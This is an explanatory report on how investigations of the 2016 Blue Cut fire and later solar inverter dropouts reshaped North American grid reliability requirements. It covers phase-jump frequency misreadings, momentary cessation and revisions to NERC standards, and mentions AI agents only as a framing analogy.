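# How Incident Investigations Change Technical Requirements: From Solar Inverters to Deployed AI

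## What is an inverter, and who decides how it must behave?

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that power lines carry. Its software settings determine what a solar or battery plant does when something goes wrong on the grid. On August 16, 2016, a wildfire in California caused brief faults on power lines, and nearly 1,200 megawatts of undamaged solar generation, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, shut off because of these settings. North American engineers and regulators took almost nine years to turn what they learned into binding rules. Their work is a well-documented case of requirement updating, which means changing a system's written technical requirements because of what an investigation found. Regulators of driverless cars and AI agents now face the same task with other machines that act before anyone can step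 in.

### Why the grid has to stay at 60 hertz

Alternating current in North America completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The spinning generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants set that frequency. Electromagnetic forces make all the generators on one grid speed up and slow down together. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of motion stored in the spinning machines, which engineers call inertia. The machines slow, and the frequency falls. North America has four main grids, called interconnections (Eastern, Western, Texas and Quebec). Each has its own frequency, which operators use to judge whether supply matches demand.

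Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through an example that shows how little time a shortfall leaves. Their grid has 30,000 megawatts of demand and 30 generators of 1,000 megawatts each. One generator fails. Customers still draw 30,000 megawatts, so each of the 29 remaining machines gives up an extra 34 megawatts from its own motion. A machine of that size stores about 4 gigawatt-seconds, enough to run at full power for four seconds, which makes 116 gigawatt-seconds for all 29. The shortfall drains that store by 1 gigawatt-second every second. Stored energy varies with the square of the speed, so if nothing else responds, the frequency after t seconds is

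f = 60 × √(1 − t/116) Hz.

That gives about 59.7 Hz after one second and 59.5 Hz just before two seconds are up.

In most of the United States, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers when the grid's frequency falls to 59.5 Hz. In Texas the threshold is 59.3 Hz. In this procedure, called underfrequency load shedding, circuit breakers disconnect a block of homes and businesses without warning to bring demand closer to the remaining supply, and they disconnect more blocks if the frequency keeps dropping. If that fails, the whole grid can go down. Most North American planners still use a strategy from the years after the 1965 Northeast blackout, according to *A Novel Underfrequency Load-Shedding Solution to Avoid Blackouts* (Jones, Sibhat and colleagues, 2025). Western utilities adopted the predecessor of their current plan in 1997, after three system-wide disturbances the year before.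 WECC, the western regional reliability body, simulated shortfalls of 10, 20 and 25 percent for its *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026).

Operators keep generating capacity in reserve so that the frequency never gets that low. When a generator slows, a control called a governor opens its steam or water valve to add power, if the generator was running below its maximum. Governors take more than half a second to act, according to NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, and inertia slows the fall in frequency until they do.

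Each balancing authority, the organization that matches supply to demand in one area, sizes its reserve to cover its most severe single contingency, the largest loss that one failure could cause. Planners also set a design loss for each interconnection. In Texas it is 2,750 megawatts. Under the requirements that Texas RE, the regional reliability body, applies there, the frequency must stay at or above 59.3 Hz after such a loss, and operators must restore the balance within 15 minutes. In the West, engineers traditionally studied the loss of two nuclear units at Palo Verde in Arizona, about 2,600 megawatts together.

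This way of planning assumes that one failure takes out one large thing. A solar plant is usually much smaller than a nuclear unit, and losing one has little effect on the grid. But if many solar plants share a setting and a single fault triggers it in all of them, the grid loses their combined output. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. In its 2023 order *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees the high-voltage grid, warned that the combined loss could be much greater than the most severe single contingency. A larger loss also leaves less time to respond. In the example above, losing 2,000 megawatts instead of 1,000 would bring the grid to 59.5 Hz in about one second.

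The share of such plants is rising quickly. Robb (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that wind, solar, battery and hybrid plants would grow from 12 percent of the resources that meet summer peak demand to 34 percent by 2035. Robb heads the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which investigates grid disturbances and writes and enforces reliability standards.

### What an inverter does in a disturbance

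A spinning generator steadies the grid automatically. Its heavy rotor gives up energy the instant the frequency drops, and the generator can briefly push four to seven times its rated current into a short circuit, which helps protective equipment find the fault. An inverter either has no such rotor behind it or, as in modern wind turbines, has one that the electronics largely isolate from the grid. Its switches are sensitive and can supply little extra current. NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) explains that physical properties drive the spinning machine, while power electronics and software drive the inverter-based resource. An inverter-based resource is a solar, wind, battery or similar plant that connects to the grid through inverters or converters.

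Software control can help the grid. Denholm and colleagues report that a solar plant holding back some of its output can move across its full range in under a second, while most conventional plants change output by less than 2 percent of capacity per second. They conclude that falling inertia is not a significant barrier to far more wind, solar and storage in most of the country. But inverters have to be programmed to respond this way, and FERC found that some plants lacked the settings to support voltage and frequency during a disturbance.

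Almost all inverters on bulk grids are grid-following, according to the tutorial *Dynamics and Stability of Power Systems*. A grid-following inverter needs an existing voltage wave to synchronize with. It synchronizes using a control called a phase-locked loop, which tracks the timing of the wave at the inverter's terminals by continually correcting an internal copy until the two line up. The inverter estimates the grid's frequency from the speed at which that copy advances.

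A fault, which is a short circuit on a power line, can distort an inverter's estimate of grid frequency. Protective equipment normally clears the fault within a few hundredths of a second, but in that time the voltage sags, the wave loses its smooth shape and its timing can jump. If the wave suddenly slips back by 12 degrees, one-thirtieth of a cycle, a control that measures over 10 milliseconds will be off by about 3.3 Hz and read 56.7 Hz on a grid that is still at 60 Hz. Measured over a full second, the same slip causes an error of only 0.03 Hz. The generators have not slowed, and the two readings differ only because they were taken over different lengths of time. Karimipour (2025), in *Investigating Disturbance-Induced Misoperation*, identifies a voltage drop combined with a jump in timing as one root cause of inverter malfunctions, and argues that planners need to study the whole system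 instead of relying on each plant's compliance with standards.

Inverters also respond to the size of the voltage. Engineers express voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so one threshold can apply to equipment of any rating. On a 500-kilovolt line, 0.9 per unit is 450 kilovolts.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), on the California event, describes three operating modes. In continuous operation, the inverter feeds current into the grid. In momentary cessation, it stops feeding current but stays electrically connected. This happens when the voltage falls below 0.9 or rises above 1.1 per unit. When the voltage returns to range, the current resumes after a short delay, by default 50 milliseconds to one second, and rises at a set rate. In a trip, the inverter shuts down, may physically disconnect, and typically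 waits about five minutes before restarting. For the same loss of power, a trip does more harm than momentary cessation because reserves must replace the lost output for minutes, but a plant that recovers slowly from momentary cessation can also leave a shortfall.

Some manufacturers long described momentary cessation as "ride-through" because the inverter never disconnected. Grid engineers disagreed, using the term to mean that a plant should keep working through the disturbance. In *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), FERC sided with the engineers and approved a definition that requires a plant to remain connected and continue to operate.

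An inverter is autonomous in a narrow sense. It takes a measurement, compares it with a threshold and acts, all within milliseconds and without anyone's approval. Operators in the control room cannot intervene and may not notice. Southern California Edison, the utility whose lines the 2016 fire reached, took readings of solar output about once every four seconds, so an inverter could stop and recover between two readings. But the inverter has no aims of its own, and people decided beforehand how it would respond. A manufacturer chose the default settings, a plant owner accepted or changed them, and somebody wrote the rules that both were trying to meet.

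### Who writes the rules, and who has to obey them

Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in August 2005. Under this section, codified in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, FERC certifies a single organization to write and enforce reliability standards for the bulk power system, the high-voltage grid and the large plants connected to it. In 2006, FERC certified NERC, a nonprofit corporation that by law is not a government agency.

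NERC drafts each standard in a process open to industry and files it with FERC. FERC approves the standard if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. Otherwise FERC sends it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a specific matter by a deadline, but NERC still writes it. Once a standard takes effect, the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system must comply.

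Six regional bodies carry out audits and investigations under NERC's oversight, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, and FERC reviews the penalties. FERC says the 2005 law allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million. A penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take account of efforts to fix it.

This authority is limited, and inverters often fell outside it. Section 215 excludes local distribution lines, and with them most rooftop solar. It does not let NERC or FERC order anyone to build new capacity. NERC's size thresholds also left out many larger plants, because most new inverter-based plants were connecting at under 100 kilovolts or had a capacity below 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts), according to NERC's *Improvements to Interconnection Requirements for BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resources* (2019). The first standards, which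 FERC approved in 2007, were written for a grid made up almost entirely of spinning generators.

That 2019 document is a reliability guideline, the mildest of NERC's instruments, which publishes technical advice that nobody has to follow. NERC sends alerts directly to registered companies. Level 1 is advisory, Level 2 recommends particular steps and Level 3 lists "essential actions". Companies that receive a Level 2 or Level 3 alert have to report back, but they can do so without having carried out the actions. For a draft Level 3 alert on data centers and similar loads, NERC (2026) planned multiple-choice and open-text questions to gauge how far recipients had carried them out. Only a reliability standard carries a penalty for failing to meet the technical requirement itself.

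IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, publishes interconnection standards, which are technical specifications for connecting equipment to the grid. IEEE 1547 covers equipment on local distribution lines, and IEEE 2800, from 2022, covers plants on the transmission system. Both are voluntary until a regulator or utility adopts them or a contract requires them. California in effect adopted such requirements through Rule 21, a tariff that the state's utility regulator approved. It requires inverters on distribution lines to provide ride-through and other functions.

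UL, the testing company formerly known as Underwriters Laboratories, certifies inverters under its standard UL 1741, which draws many of its tests from IEEE 1547. The National Electrical Code requires certified inverters, and it applies to solar developers because they are not utilities. Each large plant also signs an interconnection agreement with the grid owner, sometimes with the regional grid operator as a third party, and the terms can differ between plants.

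| Instrument | Who issues it | What happens if a plant owner ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability guideline | NERC | Nothing |
| Alert | NERC | Recipients of Levels 2 and 3 must report back; the recommended steps carry no direct penalty |
| Interconnection standard | IEEE | Nothing, until a regulator, utility or contract adopts it |
| Product certification | UL | The inverter does not meet the electrical code |
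| Interconnection agreement | Grid owner and plant owner | Breach of contract |
| Reliability standard | NERC, with FERC's approval | Fines, if the owner and plant fall within NERC's jurisdiction |

In 2016 these rules contradicted one another. IEEE 1547, which dated from 2003, called for equipment to disconnect readily, mainly to prevent islanding, in which small generators keep a stretch of local line live after the utility has cut it off. The second version of NERC's standard on generator protection, PRC-024, took effect on June 1, 2016, eleven weeks before the fire. It prohibited a generator's protection from disconnecting it within certain ranges of voltage and frequency. NERC found that many manufacturers nevertheless used the IEEE values as defaults for inverters on the high-voltage grid, partly because developers needed the UL certificate.

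Some contracts in California were also contradictory. They required solar plants to remain online through any transmission fault, but the same clause allowed them to "cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault". A developer could buy certified equipment and comply with the contract, yet still own a plant that stopped supplying current when a line faulted. NERC suggested that a standard for large transmission-connected plants, which UL could test against, might ease the conflict. IEEE published its standard for such plants, IEEE 2800, five years later.

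## What happened during the Blue Cut fire, and how was the cause found?

The Blue Cut fire started at 10:36 a.m. on August 16, 2016, in the Cajon Pass, a gap in the mountains northeast of Los Angeles. It spread quickly toward a corridor with three 500-kilovolt lines owned by Southern California Edison and two 287-kilovolt lines owned by the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. Wildfire smoke can short-circuit a power line, according to *Tariff Amendment to Mitigate Temporary Losses of Inverter-based Generators* (2019) by the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. By the end of the day the fire had caused 15 faults, 13 on Edison's lines and two on the city's. Protective equipment cleared every fault normally, but solar output dropped after four of them.

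The largest loss of solar output came at 11:45 a.m., when a fault connected two of the three conductors of a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault in 2.49 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds. Edison's monitoring system then showed a drop of 1,178 megawatts. Three more faults that afternoon, each between one conductor and the ground, reduced output by 234, 311 and 30 megawatts. NERC found that none of the faults had cut a solar plant off from live lines. The plants stopped producing because of how their inverters responded.

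About two-thirds of the lost output came back within roughly five minutes. Three plants with a combined 400 megawatts stayed down until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to hold back. NERC noted that the afternoon losses might have been larger if those plants had been running. The 1,178-megawatt figure may also be an underestimate, because Edison took readings only once every four seconds.

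The frequency of the western grid fell to 59.867 Hz and recovered in about seven minutes. That is well above the 59.5 Hz at which automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (2026) describes the event as a blackout, but reserves at other power plants covered the loss. The dip was also about what engineers would expect for a loss of that size. From 2012 to 2015, the western grid settled on average 0.1 Hz lower for every 1,344 megawatts it lost, and the lowest point was about 1.525 times as deep as the level where it settled. For 1,178 megawatts, that gives

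0.1 × (1,178 ÷ 1,344) × 1.525 = 0.134 Hz,

or a low point of 59.866 Hz. The grid handled the loss as it would have handled the failure of one large power station. What worried the engineers was that no power station had failed.

### How the investigators traced the false reading

Edison began the investigation and asked CAISO to join. The two then took their concerns to WECC and NERC, according to *Loss of Solar Resources During Transmission Disturbances* (Fonte, 2017), a slide presentation by a senior adviser at CAISO. NERC's Operating Committee set up a joint task force with WECC. Of its 30 listed participants, nine worked for equipment makers (General Electric, Mitsubishi, SMA, Solectria and Power Electronics). Others came from solar developers, utilities and grid operators, and FERC sent an observer. The manufacturers' participation mattered because they knew how the inverters worked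 inside, and NERC has legal authority only over the users, owners and operators of the grid.

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) recounts that investigators gathered data from 26 solar developments that used inverters from ten manufacturers. Owners attributed the "trips" to low frequency, low voltage, high voltage, excess direct current and, in one case, loss of synchronism.

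The low-frequency reports could not have been accurate. These inverters tripped if they measured 57 Hz or less for 10 milliseconds, but a network of frequency monitors showed that the western grid never fell below 59.867 Hz. Generators on one grid turn in step, so a real fall to 57 Hz in Southern California would have shown up across the West.

To find out what the inverters had measured, the manufacturers took voltage waveforms that digital fault recorders at the substations had captured during the fault and played them back into their own inverters. In one inverter model, the phase-locked loop, which tracks the timing of the voltage wave, produced a frequency far below the true one and very close to the 57 Hz trip setting.

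NERC attributed about 700 megawatts of the loss to this error, which affected only one manufacturer's inverters. The replay reproduced the false reading in real equipment, and the result was consistent with both the owners' reports and the true frequency of the grid. The replay was not a perfect reconstruction, because the recordings came from substations and not from the terminals of the inverters that tripped, but NERC treated the cause as settled.

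Part of the problem was that the inverters reacted too quickly. Schriver, the chief operating officer of a forum for power plant owners, wrote in ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* that they could sense a disturbance and stop supplying current before the line's protection had cleared the fault, which takes about three cycles. The inverters were reacting to the distorted wave during the fault, when a frequency measurement is least reliable.

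### Illustration: how a 20-degree jump looks like 56.7 Hz

A high-voltage line carries three voltage waves, each a third of a cycle (120 degrees) apart. When a fault connects two of the conductors, their voltages move toward each other and the timing of both waves shifts abruptly, which engineers call a phase jump. The jump shrinks with electrical distance from the fault. NERC counted four phase jumps in the wave recorded during the 11:45 event.

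Suppose that the wave at a solar plant slips back by 20 degrees, and that the inverter estimates frequency by measuring how far the wave has advanced over one cycle, 0.0167 seconds. (Both numbers are assumptions for the sake of the example, not measurements from the fire.) Twenty degrees is 20/360 of a cycle, so the error is

(20 ÷ 360) ÷ 0.0167 = 3.3 Hz.

The inverter measures 56.7 Hz while the grid is still at 60 Hz. Any measurement that includes the jump has the same error, so the false reading lasts a full cycle, about 17 milliseconds. The inverter shuts down because its trip time is 10 milliseconds.

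With a five-second delay, the inverter trips only if the frequency stays below 57 Hz continuously for five seconds. One cycle after the jump, the measurement no longer includes it, so the reading returns to 60 Hz and the timer resets after only one three-hundredth of the time needed for a trip. When protective equipment clears the fault, about two and a half cycles after it began, the wave jumps forward again and the inverter reads 63.3 Hz for one cycle. The whole episode lasts about 58 milliseconds. In a real emergency, with too little generation to meet demand, the frequency would stay low, the timer would run out and the inverter would still shut down.

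A real phase-locked loop corrects its estimate continually instead of measuring over a fixed window, so the size and duration of the error depend on how the manufacturer tuned it. But the delay has the same cause.

The manufacturer and CAISO agreed on a delay before tripping of five seconds for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. They also agreed to cut the wait before restarting from about five minutes to 150 seconds, so future trips would do less harm. The new low-frequency delay was 500 times as long as the old one. The manufacturer is unlikely to have accepted that if the hardware had needed the faster trip, so the original setting was probably not protecting much.

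The delay fixes only the frequency trip, and a phase jump can also set off other protective functions. Darbali-Zamora, Johnson and colleagues tested two smaller inverters in a laboratory for *Evaluation of Photovoltaic Inverters Under Balanced and Unbalanced Voltage Phase Angle Jump*. They used a sequence that IEEE later adopted for equipment on local lines. The sequence shifts all three phases by 20 degrees, or one phase by 60 degrees. One inverter passed every test, although its software predated the requirement. The other shut down 0.16 seconds after a 60-degree shift on one phase and reported an overvoltage error. The researchers suspected that the jump had corrupted its voltage calculation.

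### Why other inverters stopped

Another 450 megawatts or so was lost through momentary cessation, the brief stop in supplying current that most inverters made whenever the voltage fell below 0.9 per unit. Owners had reported these stops as low-voltage trips, but the investigators found that the inverters had stayed connected. An inverter has to limit its current in a deep voltage dip, because delivering the same power at half the normal voltage takes twice the current, and its switches cannot carry much more than their rating. But this limit does not explain why an inverter should stop altogether at 0.9 per unit, only a tenth below normal voltage.

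Plant owners told the investigators that these inverters took between 0.1 and 10 seconds to return to full output, with most taking two to five. On August 16, however, output took about two minutes to recover, from 11:45:15 to 11:47:15. *Momentary Cessation* (Guttromson and Behnke, 2020), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the task force's later explanation. Each plant has a central controller that limits how fast its total output may rise, and in some plants this limit delayed the recovery by up to two minutes.

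Roughly 100 megawatts more tripped because of excess current on the direct-current side, the side facing the solar panels, after the inverters had begun momentary cessation. The manufacturers had not found the reason when NERC published its report in June 2017, and Fonte still listed it as unexplained in late July. (The three amounts add up to a little more than 1,178 megawatts because all of them are approximate.)

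Guttromson and Behnke report that the computer models used to plan the western grid predicted no loss of large-scale solar for these faults. Engineers had developed the standard solar models between 2009 and 2014, when momentary cessation was not yet common in North America, and the models could not represent it directly. Rooftop solar fared better than the large plants. Edison studied customer demand during the 11:45 event and saw no noticeable loss from small systems on local lines.

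### Eleven events in nine months

Once Edison and CAISO knew what to look for, they found more cases. NERC's report lists 11 faults between August 16, 2016 and May 10, 2017 that made solar plants drop output. Four happened on the day of the fire. These are the other seven:

| Date and time | Location of fault | Loss according to NERC (MW) | Loss according to CAISO (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6, 2016, 1:17 p.m. | 220 kV line | 490 | 755 |
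| September 12, 2016, 5:40 p.m. | 500 kV line | 62 | not listed |
| November 12, 2016, 10:00 a.m. | 500 kV circuit breaker | 231 | 231 |
| February 6, 2017, 12:13 p.m. | 500 kV line | 319 | 740 |
| February 6, 2017, 12:31 p.m. | 500 kV line | 38 | not listed |
| February 6, 2017, 1:03 p.m. | 500 kV line | 543 | not listed |
| May 10, 2017 | 500 kV line | 579 | 543 |

The two organizations' figures differ by hundreds of megawatts for some events. CAISO said its figures were approximate because data on inverters was difficult to collect after the fact. Edison's readings were four seconds apart, so they may also have missed some events entirely.

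The list still changed how the engineers saw the problem. Most of the later faults were between one conductor and the ground, which disturbs the timing of the waves less than the fault at 11:45 did. Some led to the loss of hundreds of megawatts anyway, so the problem did not require an unusual wildfire. But the list begins on the day of the fire, so it cannot show how long inverters had been behaving this way or whether the problem was growing.

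CAISO had reason to worry either way, because it had recorded as much as 9,800 megawatts of output from large solar plants, not counting rooftop solar. On days of low demand, those plants had met up to 47 percent of the load in its area.

### How much solar could one fault stop?

WECC and Edison each simulated a worse fault. They modeled a short circuit across all three conductors at 500 kilovolts, the usual worst case in planning studies, and assumed that every large solar plant in the study area had the same settings. WECC started from the state of the grid on March 2, 2017, when solar output set a record of 9,066 megawatts. Edison used a winter scenario with high demand and as much solar as it could reasonably include.

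In WECC's simulation, a four-cycle fault at Edison's Lugo substation pushed the voltage below 0.9 per unit at plants producing about 7,200 megawatts. That is almost three times the output of two Palo Verde nuclear units, the loss western engineers had traditionally planned for. The outcome depended on how the inverters behaved.

| Simulation | Behavior below 0.9 per unit | Solar output affected (MW) | Lowest frequency (Hz) |
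|---|---|---|---|
| WECC | All stop, then return to full output within one second | about 7,200 | 59.84 |
| WECC | All trip | about 7,200 | 59.37 |
| Edison | All trip | 5,563 | 59.62 |

In WECC's simulation of every inverter tripping, the frequency fell below 59.5 Hz, the threshold at which customers would have lost power. The calculation from past losses, done the same way as for August 16, gives an even lower frequency of about 59.18 Hz for a loss of 7,200 megawatts. In Edison's version of the all-trip case, the frequency stayed above the threshold, mainly because Edison assumed different power plants in operation and a different response from customers' equipment. NERC called the all-trip case highly unlikely, since inverters generally do not trip just because the voltage is below 0.9 per unit.

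In the task force's simulations, the frequency stayed above 59.5 Hz if the inverters stopped only briefly, even when they took ten seconds to recover. The task force chose five seconds as the longest acceptable recovery time, to leave some margin. It acknowledged that its results might be slightly optimistic, because the models left out the short delay before an inverter starts to recover. The models also could not represent the false frequency readings, and the engineers assumed that the new settings would solve that problem.

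The 7,200 megawatts is the most that could stop if all the plants used the same 0.9 threshold during a severe fault at a bad location. When WECC simulated the actual fault, about 4,000 megawatts entered momentary cessation in its model, compared with roughly 450 megawatts on the day. Brief stops that Edison's readings missed and solar growth since August may explain some of the gap, but most plants evidently did not behave as modeled.

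The simulations were more useful for comparing settings. With a threshold of 0.75 per unit, the affected output in WECC's simulation dropped from about 7,200 to 5,421 megawatts. Edison found that hardly any inverters stopped with a threshold of 0.5. A fault lowers voltage sharply nearby and slightly at greater distances, so a sensitive threshold can stop inverters across a wide area. Solar developers also tend to build near one another, where there is sun, cheap land and a transmission line, so a single fault can affect many plants.

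### How the written rules contributed

The 57 Hz trip setting came from PRC-024-2, the NERC standard that was supposed to keep generators connected. Its text, available as WECC's *Generator Frequency and Voltage Protective Relay Settings*, requires owners to set their protection so that it does not trip a generator within a "no trip zone" of frequency and time. A table defines the zone for each grid. For low frequency in the West, it reads:

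| Frequency (Hz) | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 57.0 or less | Instantaneous trip |
| 57.3 or less | 0.75 |
| 57.8 or less | 7.5 |
| 58.4 or less | 30 |
| 59.4 or less | 180 |
| Above 59.4 | Continuous operation |

The times in the table are minimums. At 57.8 Hz, for example, a generator must stay connected for at least 7.5 seconds before its owner may let it trip. At 57 Hz the minimum is zero, so the owner may let it trip immediately. But the table entry is "Instantaneous trip", which the manufacturer and the solar developer read as a requirement, so they set the inverters to shut down within 10 milliseconds.

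The rest of the standard does not support that reading. A footnote says that owners do not have to install frequency protection at all, which would make no sense if the standard required a trip. CAISO told FERC that generators are "not required to trip in any circumstance". The mistake is still easy to understand, because many manufacturers took their default settings, including the five-minute wait before restarting, from the amended version of IEEE 1547, the standard for equipment on local lines. That version contained requirements to trip but none to ride through a disturbance.

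The same misreading could have done more harm in Texas or on the Eastern grid. When frequency is measured over one cycle, a phase jump of 18 degrees produces a false reading of 57 Hz. The table's cutoff for instantaneous tripping is 57.5 Hz in Texas and 57.8 Hz on the Eastern grid, so jumps of 15 and 13 degrees would be enough. Quebec's cutoff is 55.5 Hz, which would require a jump of about 27 degrees.

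Momentary cessation exposed a different weakness in PRC-024-2. The standard has a similar table for voltage, which does not allow a generator to trip on low voltage within the first 0.15 seconds, however deep the dip. The fault at 11:45 lasted less than a third of that time. But the standard was written with conventional generators and protective relays in mind, and it prohibits only tripping. Solar owners and inverter makers argued that an inverter in momentary cessation had not tripped, so it could stop supplying current inside the no-trip zone. Some interconnection agreements explicitly allowed this.

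CAISO concluded that the losses happened even though the plants generally complied with the rules. If so, stricter enforcement would not have prevented them. NERC's chief executive told a FERC conference in 2018 that "nobody ever told the inverter owners how to program them". That fits momentary cessation well, but it is a weaker fit for the 700 megawatts of frequency trips, where the manufacturer had followed what looked like an instruction in a binding standard.

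### What NERC recommended

NERC published its findings in June 2017, about ten months after the fire. Its main recommendations were:

- Plant owners should set inverters that use momentary cessation to return to full output within five seconds, if the equipment can do it.
- NERC should consider rewriting PRC-024-2 to make clear that a generator outside the no-trip zone *may* trip but does not have to, and to require a delay at the lowest frequencies.
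- NERC should also consider prohibiting momentary cessation inside the no-trip zone, and should clarify which equipment limitations excuse a plant from the standard.
- NERC should alert plant owners across North America and ask grid operators to assess the risk in their own areas.
- NERC and WECC should study momentary cessation at higher levels of solar, and then decide whether the design loss for the western grid is still large enough.
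- NERC should work with FERC, IEEE, UL, the publisher of the National Electrical Code and the states to remove the conflicts between their rules. One option was a new standard for inverters on the transmission system.

NERC sent the alert on June 20. The frequency repair was already under way and worked in the next big event, although momentary cessation continued. NERC concluded that inverters should measure frequency with a minimum delay or a filter, but for PRC-024-2 it recommended only a review of whether the standard should require a delay.

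Older equipment was part of the reason for caution. Schriver quoted a manufacturer who called five-year-old inverter technology "ancient". At least one manufacturer estimated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to stop using momentary cessation, though NERC did not report a figure for the industry. Some older inverters lacked suitable hardware. Others needed new control software, which engineers who had not worked on the original design would have to write and test, possibly after rebuilding a laboratory that the company had dismantled. Some manufacturers had gone out of business. If replacement inverters no longer came in the right direct-current voltage, the owner would also have to rearrange the solar panels.

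NERC therefore treated new and old equipment differently. It said any inverter connected from then on should be *capable* of supplying current throughout a voltage disturbance, so that owners could switch the function on if a later rule required it. For existing plants, it asked for faster recovery where possible.

CAISO also had to run the grid while the old settings were still in use. According to Fonte, it temporarily bought extra reserves and asked NERC to clarify PRC-024. It began surveying plant owners to build a database of inverter models and settings, and it changed its application form to require those details from developers before new plants connected.

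## Why did solar plants keep dropping out after the first repair?

The repair for the false frequency readings worked. On October 9, 2017, almost 14 months after the Blue Cut fire, the Canyon 2 fire caused two faults on power lines about 30 miles east of Los Angeles. Both were short circuits between two conductors, like the fault that had set off the false readings in 2016. This time no inverter shut down because of frequency. By then the manufacturer had installed the five-second delay on more than 97 percent of its inverters on CAISO's high-voltage grid, according to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018).

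Solar output still fell by 682 megawatts after the first fault and by 937 megawatts after the second, two minutes later. NERC had blamed false frequency readings for about 700 of the 1,178 megawatts lost at Blue Cut. With that cause gone, the largest loss was still only a fifth smaller than Blue Cut's. The fires burned in different places, so the comparison is rough, but the inverters' other weaknesses could evidently cause large losses on their own.

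### What stopped the inverters in 2017

Most of the inverters that tripped reacted to voltage spikes lasting less than one cycle. In PRC-024-2, the NERC standard on protection settings, the high-voltage table is much like the frequency table and lists "Instantaneous Trip" for 1.2 per unit and above. The table is based on conventional relays, which filter the voltage wave and use its root-mean-square (RMS) value, a kind of average over the cycle. Some inverter makers instead compared the threshold with raw voltage, measured thousands of times a second. In one recording from the fire, the voltage stayed above 1.4 times its normal peak for a thousandth of a second, or 0.06 of a cycle.

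Suppose that such a spike sits on the crest of an otherwise normal wave. The raw reading is 1.4 per unit, far over the threshold. The RMS value for the whole cycle is about

√(1 + 2 × 0.06 × (1.4² − 1)) = 1.06 per unit,

which is within the range for continuous operation. A relay would ignore the spike, and the inverter shuts down.

The shutdown did not protect the inverter from the spike either, because the inverter's circuit breaker takes two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds) to open, and the spike ends well before then. Surge arresters protect the equipment from spikes this short.

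NERC and WECC suspected that the voltage spikes came from the capacitors that many solar plants use to support their internal voltage. If the inverters stop supplying current during a fault (momentary cessation) and take a cycle or two to return, the capacitors may briefly push the plant's voltage too high. Grid owners' instruments at the edge of the plants did not record these spikes. If this explanation is right, momentary cessation helped cause some of the trips, but the investigators said that confirming it would require detailed simulations.

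High voltage can also drive current backward into the solar panels. One manufacturer treated this as a major fault that a technician had to reset by hand, and its inverters stayed off for 81 minutes on average. Other inverters tripped because the phase-locked loop briefly lost track of the voltage wave, called loss of synchronism. NERC and WECC saw little danger to the equipment in either case. They advised that inverters that lose synchronism should hold their last known timing and keep supplying current until they resynchronize.

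Most of the affected inverters that did not trip went into momentary cessation, usually at the same 0.9 per unit threshold as in 2016. Plant controllers then slowed their return, as some had at Blue Cut, by limiting how fast output could rise. This limit is meant to help the grid operator balance supply and demand. Inverters do not respond to the controller during a voltage dip. When the voltage recovers, they start responding again, and the controller applies its limit to the output that has not yet been restored.

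The misreading of PRC-024-2 had also persisted. All the owners who answered the investigators had based their trip settings on the standard's voltage curve, and some still believed that an inverter *must* trip outside it. NERC had tried to correct this in its Blue Cut report four months earlier. NERC wanted owners to set the thresholds as wide as their equipment could tolerate.

### How fast should a plant recover?

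In June 2017, NERC recommended its first target, a five-second recovery, to bring the power back before the grid's frequency reached its lowest point. Five seconds was too long even for that purpose. After the larger Canyon 2 fault, the frequency reached its lowest point in about 3.3 seconds, when a plant taking five seconds to recover would still have been short of full output.

The February 2018 report cut the recovery target to half a second. NERC's task force had begun simulating the whole western grid, and its first results showed possible stability problems over a wide area when recovery took longer. Stability means that generators in different regions stay in step while power reroutes around a sudden loss of generation, and whether they do depends largely on the first second or so. NERC and WECC also advised against momentary cessation in any new plant. Existing plants were to stop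 using it wherever their equipment allowed, and the half-second target applied to plants that could not stop.

NERC sent owners more detailed advice in an alert on May 1, 2018. It said that inverters that still needed momentary cessation should use the lowest possible voltage threshold, wait no more than about one to three cycles after the voltage recovered, and then raise their output by at least 100 percent per second. An inverter that stops completely and follows this advice takes about one second to return to full power. By 2020 NERC and WECC were asking for one second, which was a fifth of the time originally allowed but longer than the half second advised in early 2018.

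### What happened from 2018 to 2023

| Date | Event | Solar output lost (MW) | Main causes | Had NERC described them before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2017 | Canyon 2 fire | 682, then 937 | Voltage spikes, momentary cessation | Momentary cessation only |
| April 20, 2018 | Angeles Forest | 877 | Momentary cessation, voltage spikes | Yes |
| May 11, 2018 | Palmdale Roost | 711 | Momentary cessation, voltage spikes | Yes |
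| July 7, 2020 | San Fernando | 205, then 1,000 | Momentary cessation with slow recovery | Yes |
| May 9, 2021 | Odessa, Texas | 1,112 (1,340 with other plants) | Loss of synchronism | Yes |
| June 26, 2021 | Odessa, Texas | 518, then 179 | Excess current, low voltage, voltage spikes, an unexplained fault code | Partly |
| June 4, 2022 | Odessa, Texas | 2,555 with conventional plants | Several, including excess current | Excess current, yes |
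| 2023 | Southwest Utah | 921 | Several | Yes |

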